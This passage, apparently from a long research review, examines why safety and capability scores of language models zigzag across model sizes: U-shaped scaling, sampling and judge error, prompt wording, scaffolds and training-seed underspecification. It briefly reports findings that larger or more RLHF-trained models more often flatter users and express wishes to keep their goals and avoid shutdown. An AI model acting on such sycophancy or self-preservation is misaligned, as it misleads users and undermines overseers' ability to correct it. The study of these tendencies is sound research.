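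Opposite trends can also cancel out within one benchmark. Wu and Lo (2024), in *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, divided the 14,042 questions of MMLU, a general-knowledge test, into ten levels of difficulty and compared 56 models by training compute. As compute increased, scores on the hardest questions fell and then rose, while scores on the easiest rose, dipped and rose again. The two patterns offset each other among smaller models, so the overall score stayed flat until both turned upwards.

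However, Wu and Lo defined difficulty by how well the smaller models did. Some questions must have ended up in the hardest group because those models did badly on them by chance, and larger models would do better on these even without a real change in skill. This could exaggerate the upturn, though it does not explain why scores fell first.

### Declines during training

A model can also get worse at a task as it trains on more data. *Emergent Inabilities?* (Michaelov and Bergen, 2023) tested the eight sizes of the open Pythia family at eight checkpoints each, using ten Inverse Scaling Prize tasks and two multiple-choice versions of TruthfulQA. The largest model, with 12 billion parameters, got worse at eight of the twelve tasks during pretraining. On five of those, larger models lost more accuracy than smaller ones as training continued.

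All the Pythia models were trained on the same 300 billion tokens, so differences in training data cannot explain the trend, and the five declines are some of the better evidence for an effect of size itself. However, the regression behind them treats 64 scores from only eight training runs as separate observations, so it overstates their statistical significance. Michaelov and Bergen also caution that individual models may have quirks that others of the same size would not share.

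McKenzie and colleagues tracked an Anthropic model family in the same way during training and found some much less orderly curves. On the Modus Tollens task, accuracy changed direction several times at every model size. The correct answer to every question is "yes", so a slight shift in a model's general preference for "yes" or "no" can move the score from near 0% to near 100%. Many safety tests have a similar weakness. If refusal is the right response to every prompt, a small change in a model's general readiness to refuse could change the score greatly.

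### Model-written evaluations

In *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (2022), Perez, Ringer and colleagues used large numbers of test questions written by language models to study models' attitudes towards users and towards their own future, which the contest tasks barely covered. Larger models more often repeated a user's stated opinion, a form of sycophancy, and more often expressed a wish to preserve their current goals. Models trained with more reinforcement learning from human feedback expressed a stronger wish to avoid being shut down.

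McKenzie and colleagues cite this work as a warning that post-training can introduce inverse scaling. In their example, training on human feedback pushed models towards liberal answers to political questions, and the bias grew with model size. On TruthfulQA, post-training had the opposite effect, turning a decline with size into an improvement. An effect of size measured on pretrained models therefore may not carry over to the assistants built from them.

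The self-preservation results also need careful interpretation because they record answers to a questionnaire, not actions, and those answers can be unstable. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) repeatedly asked Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 a question from this set about being disconnected, and it responded differently almost every time. A single answer would have given a misleading picture of its position.

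### Long answers and inconsistent errors

Hakim (2026) extended this research to newer models in *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models*, testing 31 models on 1,485 problems from five standard benchmarks. On 115 of the problems (7.7%), models of up to 10 billion parameters outperformed models of more than 70 billion by an average of 28.4 percentage points.

Hakim argues that large models introduce mistakes by writing long answers. To test this, he gave the 115 problems to three small and four large models again, with instructions to answer briefly, in under 50 words for mathematics and under 10 for reading comprehension. The large models' accuracy rose from 40.2% to 66.5%, while the small models' fell by 3.1 points. This cut the small models' overall lead from 44.2 points to 14.8. The large models moved ahead by 7.7 points on the mathematics problems and 15.9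 on the science problems, but the small models' lead grew slightly on BoolQ, a reading test.

The size of these effects is uncertain because Hakim selected problems on which small models had outperformed large ones. Among 1,485 problems, some would favour the small models by chance even if size made no difference. Where large models had mostly failed, almost any change of prompt could raise their scores more than lower them. A retest with a prompt that was changed by as much but did not ask for brevity would show how much of the gain came from shorter answers. Hakim also chose large models that were especially prone to long answers, and calls the two-thirds reduction in the gap an upper bound.

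The result still matters for comparisons within a family because testers usually give every size the same prompt and treat this as a fair test. A prompt that doesn't limit answer length can reduce the performance of large models more than that of small ones. None of the five benchmarks measures safety, so it is unclear whether long answers affect refusals in a similar way.

Hägele and colleagues studied how consistently models fail. They put the same question to a model at least 30 times and split its average error into two parts:

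error = bias² + variance

Bias is the part of a model's error that repeats, as when it keeps choosing the same wrong option, and variance is the part that changes from one attempt to the next. Incoherence here means variance divided by total error. Suppose a small model has a squared bias of 0.4 and a variance of 0.2, and a large one has 0.1 for each. The total error falls from 0.6 to 0.2, but incoherence rises from one third to one half. The large model makes fewer mistakes, but they are less consistent.

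Hägele and colleagues found that in Alibaba's Qwen3 family, with sizes up to 32 billion parameters, incoherence fell with size on easy MMLU questions. On the hardest questions it stayed level or rose, though they describe that trend as noisy. Incoherence also rose with size in small models they trained to imitate a mathematical optimisation procedure. They summarise the relation between size and incoherence as inconsistent. Their most robust finding is that a model's errors become less consistent the longer it reasons or acts.

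Incoherence is a share of the error, so it can rise without test scores becoming noisier. Total error shrank as models grew, and in the example above the variance itself halved. The study also resampled answers from fixed models, so it measures prediction noise, not variation between training runs.

### How much a smooth U can explain

A U-shaped curve changes direction once, but several series in the surveys of released models, such as Gemma 3's privacy scores and the probe scores for Qwen 2.5, change direction two or three times. The U-shaped curves in PaLM also spanned a 540-fold range of model sizes, while Gemma 3's step from 12 to 27 billion parameters only slightly more than doubles the size. A broad U could not produce several turns between models so close in size, although a sharp jump in one skill could occur within such a step.

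A mixture of Us can. Suppose half of a benchmark follows the worked example above, and the other half follows the same curve two sizes later:

| | Size 1 | Size 2 | Size 3 | Size 4 | Size 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First half | 45% | 18% | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Second half | 50% | 50% | 45% | 18% | 90% |
| Whole benchmark | 47.5% | 34% | 67.5% | 54% | 90% |

The overall score changes direction three times, although each half changes direction at most once. The same could happen in safety benchmarks, because they mix many kinds of harm. If it does, splitting the scores by kind of harm should remove most of the zigzag. Results from Gemma 3 are mixed, since the split straightened the curve for violence but not for illegal activity.

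The mechanism carries over to harmful requests fairly naturally. If c is the chance that a model is able to help with a request, and r is the chance that it refuses when it is able to, then

unsafe rate = c(1 − r)

With illustrative values for ability and caution of 0.1 and 0.2 in a small model, 0.8 and 0.7 in a medium one, and 1 and 0.95 in a large one, the unsafe rates are 8%, 24% and 5%. The medium model is the least safe even though it is both more able and more cautious than the small one. On this account, the small model is safe because its answers are useless, which a tester can check by reading them. But the smallest Gemma 3 model refused at least one such request outright, so lack of ability cannot fully explain its safety.

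The account's weakness is that it can fit many different patterns. Because prompts and post-training move the point at which a skill appears, the account can explain an inverse trend in one generation of a family, steady improvement in the next and, with enough subtasks, almost any zigzag. A U-shaped curve can also arise without a distractor if the probability that a training run succeeds changes with model size. To rule out such alternatives, researchers would have to measure ability and refusal separately at each size, as Zhang and colleagues did for the two parts of NeQA, and predict the combined score from them.

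## Measurement studies

Some of the rises and falls in scores across a model family come from the test rather than the models. Simple statistics can estimate how much scores will vary because a test uses a limited number of prompts. Errors from judging, prompt wording and the software around a model are harder to calculate, so researchers measure them by repeating a test with one thing changed.

### Standard errors for Gemma 3

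The standard error of a rate p over n independent prompts, √(p(1 − p)/n), follows from the variance of the score on a single prompt. That score is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, so its variance is

p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)(0 − p)² = p(1 − p)

Averaging n scores divides this variance by n, and the standard error is the square root of the result. When two models answer separate sets of prompts, the variances of their rates add up, and the difference has a standard error of

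√(p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂)

If the true rates are equal, the measured difference is within two standard errors of zero about 95% of the time. The table shows this comparison for Gemma 3, whose unsafe rate rose with model size up to 12 billion parameters and then dipped.

| Step in size | Change in unsafe rate | In standard errors, with 1,768 prompts | In standard errors, with 1,000 prompts |
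|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4 billion | +2.4 points | 2.7 | 2.1 |
| 4 to 12 billion | +6.9 points | 6.3 | 4.8 |
| 12 to 27 billion | −1.1 points | 0.9 | 0.7 |

The last column is a precaution, because a model's answers to related prompts tend to be alike, and 938 of the 1,768 prompts Deniz and colleagues used are reworded variants of harmful requests. If prompts come in groups of m and scores within a group have correlation r, the variance grows by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)r. Groups of four with a correlation of 0.26 would leave 1,768 prompts with about as much information as 1,000 independent ones. The exact number of prompts for Gemma 3 is also unclear, because its rates on cyber threats match whole numbers of answers out of 118 prompts, while the other models' rates match whole numbers out of 151.

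Published error bars often ignore such grouping. *evalci* (2026), which describes software for these calculations, notes that the correct standard error can be more than three times the usual one when a tester asks the same questions repeatedly. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that typical testing software reports standard errors 40% to 60% too small. To correct for this, it resamples whole questions, each with all its paraphrases. If the standard errors for Gemma 3 were three times as large as the 1,768-prompt figures, the rise from 4 to 12 billion parameters would still be 2.1 standard errors, but the rise from 1 to 4 billion would be only 0.9.

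Models that answer the same prompts allow a sharper comparison. Let b be the share of prompts that only the first model answers unsafely, and c the share that only the second does. The standard error of the difference is then

√((b + c − (b − c)²)/n)

Prompts on which the models agree add nothing to b or c. If the 12- and 27-billion-parameter Gemma models gave unsafe answers independently of each other, they would disagree on about 25% of prompts. With 1,768 prompts, the 1.1-point drop would reach two standard errors only if they disagreed on about 5% or fewer. Deniz and colleagues report totals for each model, which do not show how often two models disagree.

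Wang estimates that averaging over many answers to each problem reduces the standard error of a paired comparison on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, from about 4 percentage points to between 1 and 2.

### Why short series usually zigzag

If five model sizes are equally safe and their measurement errors are independent and follow the same distribution, their scores are equally likely to fall in any of 120 (5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1) orders. Only two of these orders rise or fall throughout, so the scores change direction at least once in 98% of cases. With three sizes, the figure is 67%.

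The number of turns is no more informative. Any score except the first and last is a turn if it is higher or lower than both its neighbours, which happens two times in three by chance alone. Five equally safe sizes therefore produce two turns on average.

A real trend can still produce a jagged curve. If the unsafe rate truly rises by one point at each of four steps in model size, and each measured rate has a standard error of one point, then each step has a 24% chance of appearing as a fall. The chance that at least one of the four steps does so is 66% or more.

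Gemma 3's privacy scores change direction at both middle sizes. If all four models had the same true score, chance would produce this pattern 42% of the time (in 10 of the 24 possible orders), so the pattern alone is weak evidence that the models differ. The size of the changes relative to their standard errors is better evidence. Each of the three steps between sizes is more than six times its standard error, too large to be sampling error from a limited number of prompts.

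Even this test will probably produce some false positives when a survey covers many families. Twenty families with five sizes each give 80 comparisons between neighbouring sizes. If size had no effect, about four of those differences would still exceed two standard errors by chance, and a reader who saw only those four could mistake them for real effects.

### Answers that change on resampling

Language models usually pick each token partly at random, to a degree set by a parameter called temperature. At temperature 0, the model always picks the most likely token. *The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2026) measures how often this randomness changes whether a model refuses. Larsen gave 876 harmful prompts to four models of 7 to 12 billion parameters, at four temperatures with five sampling seeds each. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku then labelled every answer as a refusal, partial help or full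 help. The table shows the share of prompts for which the five answers did not all get the same label.

| Model | Temperature 0 | Temperature 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 4.9% | 12.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.1% | 23.6% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 12.0% | 18.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 9.2% | 22.8% |
| Average | 7.8% | 19.4% |

These seeds affect how a finished model chooses its words, not how it was trained. Answers varied even at temperature 0, where in principle they should not. Llama 3.1 gave five identical answers to 73.4% of the prompts and Qwen 2.5 to only 17.6%. According to Larsen, the likely cause is tiny rounding differences in the graphics processors that run the models.

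Larsen concludes that testing each prompt once is unreliable, which is true of individual prompts. For Llama 3.1 at temperature 1.0, a single answer got the same label as the majority of five only 90.3% of the time. This figure slightly overstates the agreement because the answer being tested is one of the five.

An overall rate is much steadier, because changes on different prompts largely cancel out. Suppose 19.4% of the 876 prompts were equally likely to get a safe or an unsafe answer, and the rest always got the same result. Resampling would then give the overall rate a standard error of √(0.194 × 0.25/876), or 0.74 percentage points, and the difference between two such models would have a standard error of about one point. Such noise could produce Gemma 3's dip at 27 billion parameters but not its rise at 12 billion.

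A benchmark with many borderline requests will also give noisier results than one of the same length about clear-cut harm. Larsen calls a prompt unstable if fewer than 80% of a model's answers, across all seeds and temperatures, share a label. For Llama 3.1, 89.3% of the 112 copyright requests were unstable, but none of the 15 self-harm requests were.

Some smaller models are noisier still. In *What the Abstention Option Measures*, Rath (2026) tested models of 1 to 4 billion parameters on questions about social groups where the right answer is to decline. Resampling the answers at temperature 0.3 turned under 1% of refusals into stereotyped answers in the two models that refused most reliably, but 27% in OLMo 2 at 1 billion parameters. Anyone comparing refusals question by question could easily mistake such changes for an effect of size or training.

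### Judges and scoring rules

A judge model can give the same text different labels on different runs. Larsen examined prompts to which a model had given five identical answers at temperature 0. The judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, gave mixed labels to 1 of 643 such sets of answers from Llama 3.1 and to 9 of 154 from Qwen 2.5. The judge's random error therefore differed between two models of similar size.

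Consistent differences between judges have a larger effect. Larsen had a second judge, Llama 3.1 70B, label the answers from Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. The two judges agreed on 89.1% of answers, but their disagreements were mostly in one direction. The Llama judge counted 87.0% of the answers as refusals and the Claude judge 80.4%.

How partial answers are scored can also change the gap between two models. Gemma 3 12B refused 78.5% of the harmful prompts and Qwen 3 8B refused 92.5%, a difference of 14 points. But Gemma gave more partial answers, and counting partial answers as refusals narrows the difference to about 6 points. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) applied three scoring procedures to the same pool of answers and got average attack success rates of 68.3%, 20.0% and 26.8%, partly because the procedures differ in which of several answers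 they count.

Deniz and colleagues rescored the models' answers with Meta's Llama Guard 4. The ranking stayed nearly the same, but the scores changed by very different amounts. OpenAI's GPT-4o rose from 42.0% safe to 92.6%, while Qwen 3.5 at 27 billion parameters gained only 1.6 points. Llama Guard 4 has no category for several of the harms in the test, such as manipulation, so it tends to rate answers containing them as safe.

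A stable ranking of 20 models can also hide changes within a family. In order of size, the five Qwen 3.5 models scored 97.3%, 98.0%, 98.3%, 98.4% and 98.3% with the original judge, and 99.7%, 99.8%, 99.9%, 99.8% and 99.9% with Llama Guard 4. The scores change direction once with the original judge and twice with Llama Guard 4, although most of the steps are only a few tenths of a point. The comparison includes only the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model, so it can't show whether that family's rise in unsafe answers would also appear with a different judge.

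Incoherent answers cause a more systematic problem. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four models of 1 to 8 billion parameters on harmless tasks. After training on multiple-choice science questions, some models also answered harmful requests with a single letter. Llama Guard 3 labelled many of these meaningless replies unsafe. Qwen 3 8B's measured harmful rate rose from 6.8% to 35.8% after this training, and the researchers attribute such jumps largely to mislabelled replies.

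The researchers also compared Llama Guard's labels with those of a judge that checks only whether a model complied. The two measures tracked each other more closely in larger models, and in the 1-billion Llama model they often moved in opposite directions. The researchers suspect that small models give less coherent answers, which are harder for the judges to classify. This is still a hypothesis, because the study covered only four models from two families. It also would not explain the rise in Gemma 3's unsafe rate, because misclassified incoherent answers would make the smallest model, which had the lowest unsafe rate, look less safe.

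Software that extracts answers from longer text can go wrong in a similar way. Rath describes a common fallback rule that takes the first A, B or C anywhere in a response. For the worst-affected models in his study, which no longer kept to the requested format, the rule would have corrupted up to 91% of the readings, nearly all of them towards A. *I Used Safety Benchmarks to Test Agentic Scaffolding*, a post about a study of evaluation conditions, reports an extraction bug that created a false gap of 48 points on one benchmark. The scores looked normal, and only a manual check exposed the error.

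Experienced testers run into the same difficulty. According to the post, government institutes in the United States, Britain and Singapore ran the same mathematics benchmark on the same model in 2024 and got different results. They traced the discrepancy to differences in how they extracted answers and how long they allowed answers to be. A length limit could easily distort a comparison of model sizes, since some large models write longer answers than small ones.

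### Wording and task framing

In *SyPS*, Huang, Fu and Ren (2026) studied how prompt wording changes sycophancy in nine open models of 3 to 70 billion parameters. One of their tests measures sycophancy by how often a model agrees with statements that rest on unsupported assumptions. On part of this set, a sentence asking for reassurance raised the rate of agreement by 22.4 percentage points, and an instruction to judge independently lowered it by 19.6. Paraphrases of the two sentences had nearly the same average effects (+19.8 and −18.2 points). By comparison, the 95% margin of error for Llama 3.2 3B on the full set was only about ±1.6 points.

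Huang and colleagues found that models differ in how sensitive they are to a prompt's wording. Llama 3.3, at 70 billion parameters, was the least sensitive on average, but models between 7 and 14 billion varied widely. A change in wording could therefore change the shape of the curve across sizes, not just move it up or down. For example, a prompt that asks for reassurance could produce a bump at one size that a neutral prompt would not.

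The framing of a task can affect how Gemma 3's privacy scores change with model size. Deniz and colleagues used six kinds of task to test whether a model would reveal personal details from a document. The average leak rate on four of them rises steadily with size. All the reversals in the overall score come from the other two, which involve redacting a document or treating it as a database.

| Share of prompts on which personal details leaked | 1B | 4B | 12B | 27B |
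|---|---|---|---|---|
| Redaction | 91.5% | 46.5% | 23.3% | 71.4% |
| Database | 38.4% | 84.9% | 7.6% | 17.5% |
| Average of the other four tasks | 72.9% | 81.3% | 86.0% | 89.6% |
| Average of all six tasks | 70.2% | 76.1% | 62.5% | 74.6% |

With roughly 800 prompts per task, these swings are far too large to be sampling error. The 12-billion-parameter model seems to protect privacy best only because it does unusually well on the two irregular tasks. Without them, it would rank third of the four models, and the benchmark would show steady inverse scaling. The redaction and database results still need to be explained, but as two particular skills rather than as privacy protection in general.

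### Scaffolds and answer formats

A scaffold is software that wraps a model and manages its task, for example by splitting the work into several calls. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) tested six leading models on four safety benchmarks, with and without scaffolds. Gringras registered the plan in advance, which limits the freedom to pick a favourable analysis afterwards. The current version covers 60,112 scored answers, down from 62,808 in the earlier post.

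Two of the three scaffolds changed the average safety score by less than one percentage point. The third, map-reduce, which divides a task among several worker calls and merges their results, lowered the average by 7.3 points (95% confidence interval 6.4 to 8.1). Gringras traced much of this drop to an accidental formatting change that removed the answer options from most of the worker calls, so the workers treated multiple-choice questions as open-ended.

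He then compared the two formats on identical questions. With open-ended questions, the models' share of non-sycophantic answers was 19.6 points higher, and they scored 4.8 points better on BBQ, a test of social bias. They scored 9.2 points worse on MMLU, a general-knowledge test. A program extracted the multiple-choice answers and a language model judged the open-ended ones, so these gaps reflect the scoring as well as the format. The BBQ figure is less settled than the others, because it was 16.2 points in the earlier post.

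Individual models changed much more than the averages. On the sycophancy test, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 gave 49.0% non-sycophantic answers when asked directly and 32.2% under map-reduce, while Meta's Llama 4 rose from 11.0% to 29.8%. The gap between the two models shrank from 38 points to 2.4. The six models come from different developers, so the experiment does not show how sizes within a family would respond. If the responses of those sizes differed even half as much, a dip at a middle size could appear in one set-up and vanish in another.

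The scoring rule mattered here too. Gringras re-scored the answers with a simple rule that detects refusals by keywords, and found that it would have created, reversed or exaggerated four of his five exploratory findings. He also estimated the reliability of a single safety score averaged over the four benchmarks at 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1. The confidence interval runs from 0 to 0.88, so it is unclear whether such an average measures anything consistent. One reason for caution is that Gringras built his testing software with Claude Opus 4.6, one of the models under test, although the map-reduce result holds without it.

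### Bias that differs by size

For two sizes in a family, the measured gap has three parts:

measured gap = true gap + (bias at the larger size − bias at the smaller size) + random error

Measurement bias cancels out of a comparison between two model sizes if it is the same for both. If it differs, using more prompts shrinks the random error but not the difference in bias. Suppose two equally safe models have unsafe rates near 15%, and the judge overstates the rate of one of them by 3 percentage points. With 1,000 prompts per model, the false gap is about 1.9 standard errors, and a careful reader would probably ignore it. With 100,000 prompts per model, the same gap is about 19 standard errors and looks certain.

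A tester can correct for a judge's errors by having people label a sample of answers from each size. The sample gives the judge's hit rate and false alarm rate at that size, and rearranging the earlier formula for the measured rate gives

true rate = (measured rate − false alarm rate) / (hit rate − false alarm rate)

In the earlier example from Chouldechova and colleagues, two equally safe systems had measured rates of 60% and 46%. The correction formula gives 50% for both, but it divides by 0.6, which makes the random error two thirds larger. The judge's error rates are also estimates. If people label 100 harmful answers from the first system, the uncertainty in the judge's hit rate alone adds a standard error of 2.5 points to the corrected result.

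Existing checks by human labellers are rarely detailed enough to show whether a judge's accuracy varies with model size. Huang and colleagues had people label 500 open-ended answers, and the judge agreed with them 86.4% of the time, excluding unclear cases. They report that figure for all models together, so the judge could be accurate on large models and poor on small ones. Deniz and colleagues had people check whether 200 of the prompts were really harmful, but not whether the judge labelled the models' answers correctly.

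A check that takes less work is to test one model twice as if it were two models, which *A Calibrated Instrument* calls a null test. Any gap between the two results must then come from the test. If the gap is often larger than the reported error bars allow, the bars are too narrow. But a null test cannot reveal a bias that depends on model size, because a judge that scores a small model's answers incorrectly will do so in both runs.

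## Underspecification and chance in training

Chance differences in training could explain the sharp rise in Gemma 3's unsafe rate between 4 and 12 billion parameters, although sampling error cannot. A second 12-billion-parameter model trained the same way might have refused more or fewer requests. Research on underspecification gives some idea of how large such differences can be and why ordinary tests miss them.

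### Equal scores, different behaviour

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on held-out data, meaning test examples of the same kind as the training data but not used in training. These models may behave very differently on other inputs. Arbitrary choices such as the random seed determine which one the developer gets.

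Underspecification differs from the more familiar failure in which every model learns the same wrong lesson from the training data. For example, doctors often draw ink marks around skin lesions they suspect are cancerous, so a model trained on such photographs does best by looking for ink. Two identically trained models should share that defect. If the training procedure is underspecified, they can have different defects, and retraining will reveal the difference.

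A standard epidemic model illustrates the problem. It has two unknowns, the transmission rate β and the number of days D for which a person stays infectious. Early in an outbreak, infections grow at the rate β − 1/D, so early data determine only that difference. Infections grow by 0.3 a day both with β = 0.5 and D = 5 and with β = 0.35 and D = 20, but the share of people infected at the peak is about 23% with the first pair of values and 58% with the second. More early data would hardly help, so the forecast depends on the values from which the fitting program starts.

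To check a neural network for underspecification, D'Amour and colleagues retrain it several times, changing only something arbitrary, usually the random seed. They confirm that the copies score nearly the same on held-out data, then give them stress tests, each of which examines a specific property that the held-out test does not measure. Underspecification is likely if stress-test scores vary widely, held-out scores do not predict them, and the differences between copies are systematic.

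One experiment used 50 copies of ResNet-50, an image classifier. Their accuracy averaged 75.9% on ordinary photographs, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points, and 19.7% on heavily pixelated versions, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. The test has 50,000 images, so sampling error is only about 0.2 points. A copy's accuracy on ordinary photographs barely predicted its accuracy on pixelated ones.

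For language, the researchers pretrained BERT five times and fine-tuned each version 20 times to rate how similar two sentences are. The ratings of all 100 models agreed closely with human ratings (correlations of 0.87 to 0.90). As a stress test, they checked whether each model rated "a doctor is walking" as closer to a sentence about a man or one about a woman, and repeated this for many professions. The correlation between these gender associations and the share of women in each profession ranged from 0.3 to 0.7 across models. Models from the same pretraining run tended to resemble each other, so chance differences from pretraining persisted after fine-tuning.

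The five pretrained models also differed on StereoSet, a test of social stereotypes. Their overall scores spanned 3.35 points, a wider range than that of the top six models on the public leaderboard at the time. Those six included the small, medium and large versions of OpenAI's GPT-2, so chance alone could have changed how the three sizes ranked.

*BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (McCoy, Min and Linzen, 2019), an earlier language study, found even larger differences. The researchers fine-tuned a single pretrained BERT 100 times to judge whether one sentence implies another, varying only the starting weights of the final classifier and the order of the training examples. All 100 models scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on ordinary examples. On pairs with swapped subject and object, such as "The doctor visited the lawyer" and "The lawyer visited the doctor", accuracy ranged from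 0% to 66%, where guessing would give 50%.

McCoy and colleagues think that training has many solutions that fit the data about equally well, and that small random choices decide which one a model reaches. But the models' scores did not vary on every type of sentence. On passive sentences, for instance, every model scored 4% or less, which looks more like all of them learning the same wrong lesson than like underspecification.

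### How much the seed matters

Variation between runs isn't always greater on unfamiliar data. For *WILDS*, Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) trained models at least three times on each of ten datasets with realistic changes between training and testing, such as tumour images from a new hospital. For eight of the datasets, they report an average standard deviation of 2.6 points outside the training distribution and 2.0 inside it. The individual figures in their results table suggest a smaller difference, with averages of about 2.2 points outside and 2.1 inside if a correlation of 0.06 counts as 6 points.

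The two exceptions are Amazon product reviews, where the spread was 0.8 points outside and 0.1 inside, and CivilComments, where it was 3.6 points outside and 0.1 inside. Koh and colleagues attribute the larger spread outside to measuring performance on smaller groups, which is naturally more variable. CivilComments is still the dataset closest to a safety test, because the task is to detect toxic comments and the score is the accuracy for the demographic group on which the model does worst.

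Koh and colleagues suggest that their set-up may have reduced underspecification, because the training data came from several sources and they chose settings using a separate set of unfamiliar data. A developer who trains on many kinds of harmful request and selects checkpoints on unfamiliar ones might also see less variation. But the spread can be large even when it is similar inside and outside the training distribution. In tumour detection, it was 5.2 points inside and 6.4 points outside.

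Some apparent variation between runs comes from the limited size of the test set. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) separates this from real differences between runs by fine-tuning two sizes of BERT 1,000 times each to recognise paraphrases. The standard deviation of the test error was 0.80 points for the smaller model and 2.24 for the larger. Excluding the part due to the limited test set, the estimates were 0.21 and 2.08 points. The larger model therefore varied about ten times as much, and a developer could not have estimated its spread by retraining the smaller one.

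Sanchez, Macias Gordaliza and Bach Cuadra (2025), in *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority*, add this variation to the usual standard error:

standard error² = sampling variance + δ₁² + δ₂²

where δ₁ and δ₂ are the standard deviations between training runs for the two models. More test examples shrink only the sampling variance. In simulations with δ set to 1 point, differences had to exceed about 3 points to be convincing, however large the test. That value of δ came from small medical-imaging tests, so it may be too high for larger ones.

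The value of δ for Gemma 3 is unknown. The rise from the 4 to the 12 billion parameter model is 6.3 standard errors if sampling error is the only source of error. It would be 3.9 standard errors if δ were 1 point at each size, and 2 if δ were 2.3 points at each size.

### Why safety training may be underspecified

No experiment described so far tests an assistant's safety training, but the way this training works suggests that it is underspecified. Developers train a model on a limited set of harmful prompts, and it could learn to refuse them by reacting to alarming words, to certain topics or to the harm the user seems to intend. These rules lead to the same response on most of the training prompts, but to different responses on a harmless question that contains an alarming word or a dangerous request in polite technical language. A test made of prompts like those in training would not show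 which rule the model had learned.

*Predicting is not Understanding* (Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad, 2022) formally defines the degree of underspecification as the volume of the largest set of models that fit the training and validation data but make different predictions elsewhere, divided by the volume of all the models an architecture can represent. This ratio depends on the architecture, so sizes in one family could be underspecified to different degrees. The paper also concludes that ordinary test scores cannot identify the model that will generalise well unless the developer makes further assumptions.

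The closest evidence concerns reward models, which score an assistant's answers during post-training. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) pretrained a language model five times at each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters. For each task, they fine-tuned each version five times, producing 25 reward models per size. At each size, the models' accuracy in predicting which answers people find more helpful had a standard deviation of 0.7 points or less.

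The reward models disagreed much more when used to choose the best of 16 answers. At every size, two models from different pretraining runs picked different answers more than half the time. Some of these answers may have been almost equally good, but reward models from other pretraining runs rated the chosen answers significantly lower than the model that had picked them did.

In a summarisation task, reinforcement learning made the disagreement worse, because the language model learned to score well with the particular reward model used to train it. An assistant could therefore pick up the quirks of its reward model. Eisenstein and colleagues tested helpfulness, summarisation and factual consistency, so their results do not show that refusals would vary as much. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) also found that ten reward models built on the same partly trained Gemma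 model gave different rewards to identical answers. The direct test is to repeat safety training with new seeds, as *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) does for refusal.

### Outcomes that form two clusters

A standard deviation can summarise chance in training poorly, because the results of repeated runs do not always cluster around one average. According to *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023), McCoy's 100 fine-tuned models split into two groups on sentences with shared words. One group used grammar and did relatively well, while the other ignored word order and failed badly.

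In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) argue that such clusters can explain irregular scaling. They trained small models from scratch, with 200 seeds per size for addition and 250 for counting. They trained the addition models on numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on adding 40-digit numbers. They trained the counting models on sequences of up to 30 numbers and tested them on producing sequences of 60.

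None of the smallest addition models could solve the longer problems. At many of the larger sizes, the training runs split into a high-accuracy cluster and a low-accuracy cluster. The share of successful runs generally grew gradually with size, but the most common result jumped from failure to success at a particular size. A researcher who trained one model per size would probably see that jump and might conclude that smaller models could not learn the task.

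The two clusters remained when Zhao and colleagues measured the model's loss on the worst token in each answer, a measure that changes gradually as the model improves. This suggests that the clusters were not an artefact of strict scoring, in which one wrong digit makes a whole answer wrong.

When a curve has one run per size, its shape depends on which cluster each run lands in. If all the runs land in the same cluster, performance changes smoothly with size. A switch from the low cluster to the high one looks like a sudden breakthrough, and repeated switches make the curve oscillate. On the counting task, seed 205 gave a nearly straight line and seed 93 a sudden jump, although the data and settings were the same. Using the same seed for every size does not remove this randomness, because the starting weights it produces at one size have no meaningful relation to those at another.

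Average accuracy on counting also followed a U-shaped curve, falling and then rising as Zhao and colleagues widened four-layer models. The share of runs that reached at least 50% accuracy followed the same pattern, but the average score of those runs kept improving. The U-shape came from changes in how often runs succeeded, not from a distractor task. When the researchers added layers instead of width, average accuracy improved without falling first.

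They then looked for clusters in two larger models, Qwen2.5 with 0.5 billion and 1.5 billion parameters. They replaced the final attention layer and the output layer with random weights, then trained the models on mixtures of news text and multiple-choice questions from MMLU. They trained 80 variants of the smaller model on each mixture.

When 10% of the training data came from MMLU, the 0.5-billion-parameter variants fell into two clusters. One scored near 0% because its models did not produce valid answer options, while the other scored at least 25%, the level of random guessing. With 5% MMLU data, most variants failed, and with more than 20%, all scored around or above 25%. The clusters therefore differed mainly in whether the models had learned the answer format, not in their knowledge.

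The 1.5-billion-parameter variants consistently scored around or above 25% with the 10% mixture. The main text gives 80 variants for this model too, but an appendix mentions only 20. Even if one run in ten failed on average, 20 runs would all succeed 12% of the time.

A third experiment trained small models to turn statements into questions, and every question in the training data fitted two different grammar rules. The correct rule moves the main auxiliary verb to the front, and the wrong one moves the first auxiliary in the sentence. For "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move", the correct rule puts "Does" at the front and the wrong rule puts "Doesn't" there.

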